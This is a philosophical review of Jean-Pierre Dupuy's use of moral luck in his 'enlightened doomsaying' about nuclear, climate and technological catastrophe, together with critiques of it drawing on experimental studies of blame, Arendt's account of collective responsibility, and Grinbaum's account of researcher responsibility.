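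The assessment has to be ongoing because each forecast changes what people do, and they then have to revise it. Timing matters too, since people will not believe a very early warning and can no longer change the outcome after a very late one. Moral luck bears on the "normative" part of the assessment. If the judgement is retrospective, people will have to apply their present norms to new facts and also use those facts to revise the norms. Dupuy and Grinbaum therefore want people to review the norms themselves constantly.

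They take their example of the method in use from policing. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, said that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. This illustrates the attitude they want, but it gives little idea of what a laboratory or a ministry should do differently. They don't say who should carry out the assessment or at what point it should stop a line of research.

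Dupuy also cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Dupuy uses Joy's warning to show that serious scientists fear for human survival. He does not apply moral luck to artificial intelligence in the lecture or in the papers that repeat its argument.

### Nuclear deterrence

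During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dupuy reports two arguments that the threat to retaliate should not deter anyone. First, a leader whose country had already been destroyed would gain nothing from revenge that might end human life, so the threat is not credible. The second argument has the same form as the problem at ε = 0. Criminal law deters people partly because some of them break it and are punished. Nuclear deterrence must never fail, but if it never does, nobody sees proof that the threat is serious.

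Some strategists later concluded that deterrence required no threat. On this theory of "existential" deterrence, the mere existence of the two arsenals made destruction look like a fate that neither side wanted to tempt. Dupuy adds that near misses kept this fate believable. He cites Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, who recalled that humanity had narrowly escaped destruction dozens of times and said, "We lucked out." In Dupuy's view, these episodes gave deterrence its force rather than showing that it had failed. He advises staying close enough to the danger to remember it, but not so close that it destroys us.

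McNamara seems to describe a case of moral luck, but Dupuy does not make the connection. It would cause him trouble, because the world survived, and a purely retrospective judgement might therefore justify the nuclear policy as good paintings would justify Gauguin. Dupuy instead calls the policy madness and finds it incomprehensible that people credit it with keeping the peace. Williams's distinction between kinds of luck could help him. If the world survived only because some accident didn't happen, the policy had good extrinsic luck, which does not show that it was sound.

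### Climate

Dupuy ties moral luck most directly to climate change in the second 2010 article. He begins with the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which Al Gore imagines future generations asking what their parents were thinking and why they did not wake up in time. Gore says that people must hear that question now. At the Copenhagen climate summit, Greenpeace displayed giant posters of heads of government, aged by ten years, apologising for having done nothing, and urged them to act now and change the future.

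Dupuy thinks most people took these as figures of speech, and he asks what they could literally mean. If the future is already what it will be, nobody can change it, and if it does not exist yet, there is nothing to change. He introduces moral luck here because it makes sense of the idea that the future judges the present. Projected time is his attempt to explain how the future could be real enough to do so.

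Climate change fits Dupuy's own conditions for moral luck, which include extreme uncertainty, less well than he suggests. In the Stanford lecture, after describing the end of cheap fossil fuels, conflicts in the regions that hold them and the warming of the planet, he says, "None of what I have just said is uncertain." He could reply that people know where the present course leads but not whether humanity will leave it, which fits his point that much of the uncertainty about future warming comes from not knowing what governments will do. But humanity, if it really is a single subject, can decide to cut its emissions, whereas Gauguin could not decide to have talent. The more the uncertainty comes from humanity's own future choices, the less the outcome is a matter of luck, although the location of the tipping points remains one.

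Enlightened doomsaying has also influenced French writers known as collapsologists, who study the possible collapse of industrial society, but Dupuy rejects their approach. In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne (2025) argue that his dispute with two of them, Servigne and Stevens, is largely a misunderstanding, because the two sides mean different things by "catastrophe". Declerck and Macraigne propose another way to bring the prospect of catastrophe into the present, based on Gaston Berger's distinction between an event and a situation. In the 1950s Berger founded the French school of foresight, which Dupuy and Grinbaum criticised in 2004 for treating the future as a set of open possibilities.

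## Does the argument hold?

The published critics named below attack Dupuy's doomsaying, which he could give up and still believe in moral luck. Objections with no named critic are this report's own analysis.

### When the odds are known

When Dupuy compares the urn with the drivers, he changes the question as well as the case. He asks whether the player's bet was rational, and then whether the driver is to blame. If the answers differ, the change of question may be the reason.

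Suppose two equally careless drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and one of them hits a child. The accident does not change how irrational either drive was, just as drawing a white ball does not make it wrong to have bet on black. But many people will blame the two drivers differently, even though everyone knows the odds. The same can happen with the urn. If the player stakes his family's rent on black and loses, his family will reproach him more than if he had won, even though they also know the odds.

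So if outcomes affect moral judgement at all, they affect it under ordinary risk too. The example of the drivers is no evidence that this effect is related to radical uncertainty.

Dupuy can reply that retrospective judgement elsewhere is compatible with his 2010 claim, which was that under his conditions the judgement can *only* be retrospective. When the odds are known, people can also judge the drive beforehand, and decide that getting home does not justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a child. Without odds, he could say, only the later judgement is left. But even without a probability, people can ask before an engineer releases a new technology whether she looked for dangers, warned those exposed to them and kept a way of stopping it. Dupuy himself makes such a judgement when he tells people that they are wrong to carry on now as if the catastrophe were unreal.

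The example of Gauguin supports Dupuy's argument better than that of the drunk drivers, because the painter's decision is a one-off and shapes the person who will later judge it. Neither is true of driving home drunk, which thousands of people do every week. When Dupuy and Grinbaum replaced the painter with the driver in 2004, they gave up most of the argument.

### Blame and hindsight

Sceptics about moral luck think an outcome changes what people know, feel or punish, but not how blameworthy the agent is. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), the philosophers Kneer and Machery tested whether ordinary people have the intuition behind Nagel's puzzle.

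In one experiment by Kneer and Machery, 196 people in the United States each read one of two stories online. In one, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside the bath for five minutes to answer the phone, and returns to find him drowned. In the other, Beth does the same and finds her son standing where she left him. Participants rated how wrong and how permissible it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was and how much punishment she deserved. They judged Anna more harshly. In a second experiment, 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers. Across the experiments in which participants rated both cases, the vast majority judged the lucky and the unlucky person equally blameworthy, and their actions equally wrong and equally permissible. The outcome affected judgements about punishment significantly more than the other three judgements.

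Kneer and Machery explain the first result by hindsight. People who read only about the drowning think it was more likely, so they think the mother was more negligent for not guarding against it. Anyone who compares the two mothers can see that they took the same risk. In the few earlier studies that let people compare the two agents, about two thirds judged them alike. When researchers asked directly whether luck should make a difference, between 63% and 90% of people said no.

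Kneer and Iza Skoczeń have since continued this work in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023, listed on PhilArchive), which is based on ten preregistered studies. Nobes and co-authors (2023) point out that most experimenters have varied only what a person intended and what happened, and have paid little attention to negligence. That makes it hard to tell whether people are responding to the outcome itself or to carelessness they infer from it.

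Hindsight is a particular problem for Dupuy, because people learn more from an outcome when they did not know the odds. If everyone knows that a drive carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, one accident is no reason to revise the figure. Suppose instead that a new kind of plant has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of exploding, and its engineers think the two equally likely. If it explodes, the probability that its risk was 1 in 10 rises from 1/2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%. Observers would be right to conclude that the plant was dangerous, but not that the engineers should have known, since negligence, as Kneer and Machery note, normally depends on the odds as they stood at the time of the act.

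Dupuy would refuse to put numbers on a singular catastrophe, but the point does not depend on them. When people feel that only the outcome could show whether a choice was right, they may partly be reacting to having finally learned how dangerous it was.

Defenders of moral luck think the outcome of an act can affect how much blame a person deserves. Lang illustrates their view with two assassins, one of whom misses. They hold that the one who kills is more blameworthy because he is responsible for a death, and that the same is true of the drunken driver who kills. Lang adds that defenders still need to explain why a difference due only to luck should matter so much. Others attack the Control Principle itself. Sand and Jongsma (2020) report in *Scientists’ views on (moral) luck* that the philosophers Nathan Hanna and Robert Hartman argue that nobody can apply the principle consistently and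 that nobody has ever defended it.

A defender can also accept the experiments and say that Nagel was describing how people treat each other in practice, where they seldom see both outcomes side by side. Humanity's descendants will also know only one outcome, like the participants who read only about Anna. The experiments therefore support Dupuy's prediction that descendants will judge by results, but they also give a reason to doubt that the judgement will be fair.

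We learn much less from them about Gauguin. Anna and Beth were both careless, and neither was staking the meaning of her life on her decision, as Gauguin was. Strangers' ratings also can't measure what he could think about himself.

### From one painter to everyone

Gauguin chooses his one project himself, whereas humanity has many projects, some of which exist to undo the effects of others. Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, describe innovation as the work of many hands, which no one person controls. They quote René von Schomberg, a theorist of responsible innovation, who wrote that modern innovations "hardly ever have a single 'author'" whom people can hold responsible for their use. They are not discussing Dupuy, but their description is hard to reconcile with a choice made by a single subject.

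The best reply comes from Dupuy's former co-author Grinbaum (2015), who uses Hannah Arendt's account of collective responsibility in *The old-new meaning of the researcher's responsibility*. For Arendt, a person must be responsible for something she has not done, and the reason must be that she belongs to a group that no voluntary act of hers can dissolve. On this account, every specialist in quantum theory shares political responsibility for a world with nuclear weapons, including those who never worked on one. Arendt distinguished this responsibility from guilt because she thought that talk of collective guilt only helps the people who are actually guilty.

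This removes the need for a single author, but the comparison with Gauguin no longer applies. Arendt wrote that her interest was in "the world and not the self", whereas Williams's argument depends on the self and its project. A physicist who shares responsibility for the bomb because of her profession has no such project to succeed or fail in.

Treating humanity as one subject also hides the difference between the people who take a risk and the people who are harmed by it. In Williams's story, Gauguin's family is harmed and keeps its right to complain. If all of humanity takes Gauguin's role, no one is left in the family's position. Dupuy does imagine descendants condemning the present generation. But a technology can also harm some people alive today while others profit from it, and his account has no place for the complaints of those it harms.

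Gillouard (2020) makes a related criticism in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*. He finds no politics of catastrophe in Jonas or Dupuy, and thinks the philosopher Pierre-Henri Castel supplies one. In a thought experiment, Castel treats the end of humanity as certain within historical time, and imagines that the rich and powerful already know this and have decided to enjoy their privileges while they can. This portrayal may be unfair to the rich, but it gives everyone else a specific group to oppose, which the idea of "humanity" does not.

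It is also unclear which catastrophes would count as intrinsic failures, which show that the project itself was mistaken. An asteroid that destroyed industrial civilisation would be extrinsic bad luck. Global warming looks intrinsic, because it comes from burning fuel as people intended. A nuclear war that began with a faulty radar is harder to classify. It could be extrinsic, like Gauguin's injury on the voyage. Or one could argue that a civilisation that keeps missiles ready to fire has made such accidents part of its project. Dupuy would probably prefer the second answer, since in his theory of deterrence the accident is already part of the future. But then almost every man-made disaster is intrinsic, and Williams's distinction is no longer useful for telling them apart.

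Gauguin's case and humanity's also differ in when the judgement could be made. After some years in Tahiti, Gauguin has either painted well or not, but there is no comparable date for humanity. As long as people survive, a later disaster could overturn a favourable judgement, and if they die out, nobody will be left to make an unfavourable one. Dupuy's "too late!" therefore requires survivors who live badly enough to condemn their ancestors. He can reasonably worry about that possibility, but it does not include extinction, the outcome he most wants to prevent.

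### The gambler who wins

If the outcome determines whether a decision was justified, a reckless decision can also turn out to be justified. Suppose a company releases a self-replicating machine without any idea of the danger, and the machine happens to end hunger. A purely retrospective judgement would justify the release. The company could even anticipate being justified, just as Dupuy asks humanity to anticipate condemnation, and tell its critics to wait and see.

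Some writers on responsible innovation have a similar worry. Sand and Jongsma quote Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who fear that appeals to the unforeseeable "will allow us to escape moral accountability for our actions" and would rather stress care and responsiveness. Grinbaum and Chris Groves point out that even a careful innovator's work can have consequences that nobody intended.

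Dupuy avoids vindicating the gambler only because he also accepts Jonas's view that we have an absolute duty to preserve a habitable future. Gillouard explains that Jonas wanted people to make decisions as if a possible apocalypse were certain, however doubtful it is.

This duty makes the argument favour caution, but the duty doesn't depend on moral luck. If nobody may risk the human future, the company acted wrongly on the day it released the machine, and the end of hunger does not change that. The duty also conflicts with the claim that we can judge such choices only in retrospect, because it gives us grounds to judge them in advance. Dupuy can keep both only by limiting retrospective judgement to choices that do not put the human future at stake, but he wrote about choices that do.

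He might answer that moral luck supplies the motive. People who expect their descendants to condemn them may do what an abstract duty would not move them to do. Gillouard's reading of Jonas suggests that acceptance of the duty has to come first. Nobody spontaneously fears for people who do not exist yet. Jonas thought that people had to make themselves open to this fear, and Gillouard argues that only someone who already accepts the duty will do so.

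Projected time was Dupuy's remedy for this weakness. Gillouard objects that it suits sudden disasters that one error would set off, such as a nuclear accident, but not global warming, which comes from countless everyday activities and involves no single error to postpone. Dupuy's idea of tipping points partly answers this objection, since slow causes can lead to an abrupt collapse, but it gives no way to decide which of those activities to stop.

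Gillouard's other, deeper objection is that Dupuy wanted people to see a single fixed future, yet also tells them that they can put the catastrophe off indefinitely. They are then picturing two futures again, one in which it happens and one in which it never does. Castel likewise finds the reasoning too sophisticated to convince, and thinks it leaves people pondering how inevitable the catastrophe is. Declerck and Macraigne report that Dupuy makes the opposite complaint about the collapsologists, who in his view close off the future. Childs is more persuaded, finds "little to critique" and thinks that Dupuy's model could break the paralysis over climate change. Philosophical argument alone is unlikely to settle whether it would, because that is a question about psychology.

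Jonas's rule requires people to foresee the worst case, which they may be unable to do under radical uncertainty. Grinbaum raises this objection against precaution in general. The rule also doesn't help people choose when both options could end in ruin. For example, a scheme to cool the planet might wreck the climate, but so might doing without it. If people treat each disaster as certain, the rule forbids both options.

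Moral luck still has a smaller role, because it explains why "we followed every procedure" is not a complete answer to people harmed by a technology, even when it is true. Williams's lorry driver case already shows this without involving radical uncertainty or a collective subject.

### Fairness to researchers

The people most exposed to retrospective judgement are those who do the research. In 2020 Grinbaum set out their predicament as a syllogism:

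1. In the ethics of technology, uncertain future events are bound to occur.
2. When they occur, they retroactively alter the judgement on the scientist's conduct.
3. So a scientist whose work turns out to be harmful cannot avoid the label "thoughtless".

"Thoughtless" is Arendt's word for failing to reflect on what one is doing. The conclusion follows only if it means that other people will call the scientist thoughtless, not that she was. A sceptic about moral luck would say that she was not thoughtless if she had considered everything she could. Grinbaum himself accepts that judgements based on luck may be outrageously unjust, but he expects people to keep making them.

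He sees no theoretical solution. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that researchers study the possible impacts of their work on present and future generations. Grinbaum thinks this is bound to fail because study cannot remove the uncertainty. Constant worry about future judgement keeps a scientist from working well, but a scientist who never thinks about it really is thoughtless.

Grinbaum's answer is "trying wholeheartedly", an idea he takes partly from an eighteenth-century Jewish treatise that contrasts wholeheartedness with wavering and with acting from habit. A researcher who gives her whole attention to her work has none left for anxiety about luck, and she can value the effort more than the success. Grinbaum claims some support from a passage in which Williams discusses trying as opposed to succeeding, but Williams was describing the ideal of a morality immune to luck, which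 he rejected.

Grinbaum admits several limits:

- Nobody can become wholehearted by deciding to, so it is no use as a rule.
- Other people cannot measure it.
- Fools can be wholehearted as well.
- It does not cancel the responsibility that the public will assign, rightly in his view, if the work does harm.

Grinbaum offers wholeheartedness as a way for scientists to live with moral luck. Sand and Copeland present it as a standard for judging whether scientists acted responsibly, but it could hardly be one if observers cannot detect it.

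His own example shows the danger of wholeheartedness. In a Jewish legend, the prophet Jeremiah is so absorbed in building a golem, an artificial man, that he never considers the consequences. The golem has to point out that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the person they meet. Jeremiah then unmakes it. Grinbaum had noted in his 2015 article that a golem's maker can reverse the procedure, whereas modern technology can change the world so much that going back is hard to imagine. Wholeheartedness is therefore least safe in work that nobody can undo, which is also where Dupuy's argument matters most.

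In the summer and autumn of 2019, Sand and Jongsma held four focus groups on luck, about 90 minutes each, with 17 participants from the natural and engineering sciences, 15 of them men. Most spoke of circumstantial luck, such as meeting the right supervisor or working on a subject that became fashionable. Few mentioned luck in how their experiments turned out. The participants thought that skill, preparation and perseverance gave them real but incomplete control, and that scientists could be proud of having tried hard even when luck affected the result.

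The researchers also adapted the case of the two drivers to science, and asked whether it was fair to give a prize to the luckier of two equally able and hard-working scientists. Participants did not reject prizes as unfair to the unlucky, though some wanted to abolish them for other reasons. Several said prizes benefit society by showing which research it values and encouraging more of it.

The pride in effort fits Grinbaum's proposal. But the sample was small and self-selected, and Sand and Jongsma, who knew some of the participants beforehand, warn against generalising. They also asked about credit and prizes, not about blame for harm. They suggest that missing a prize may seem less unfair than being punished, so scientists who accept luck in prizes might still object to it in punishment.

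Sand and Jongsma conclude that philosophers should treat control as a matter of degree, because people can increase it through skill and preparation. That would make retrospective judgement less arbitrary, since a virologist who skipped a known safety test had more control over an outbreak than one whose tests could not have revealed the danger. It would not help with two researchers who took equal care. Sand and Jongsma concede the same about the drunken drivers, who are alike in skill and virtue and differ only in what happened.
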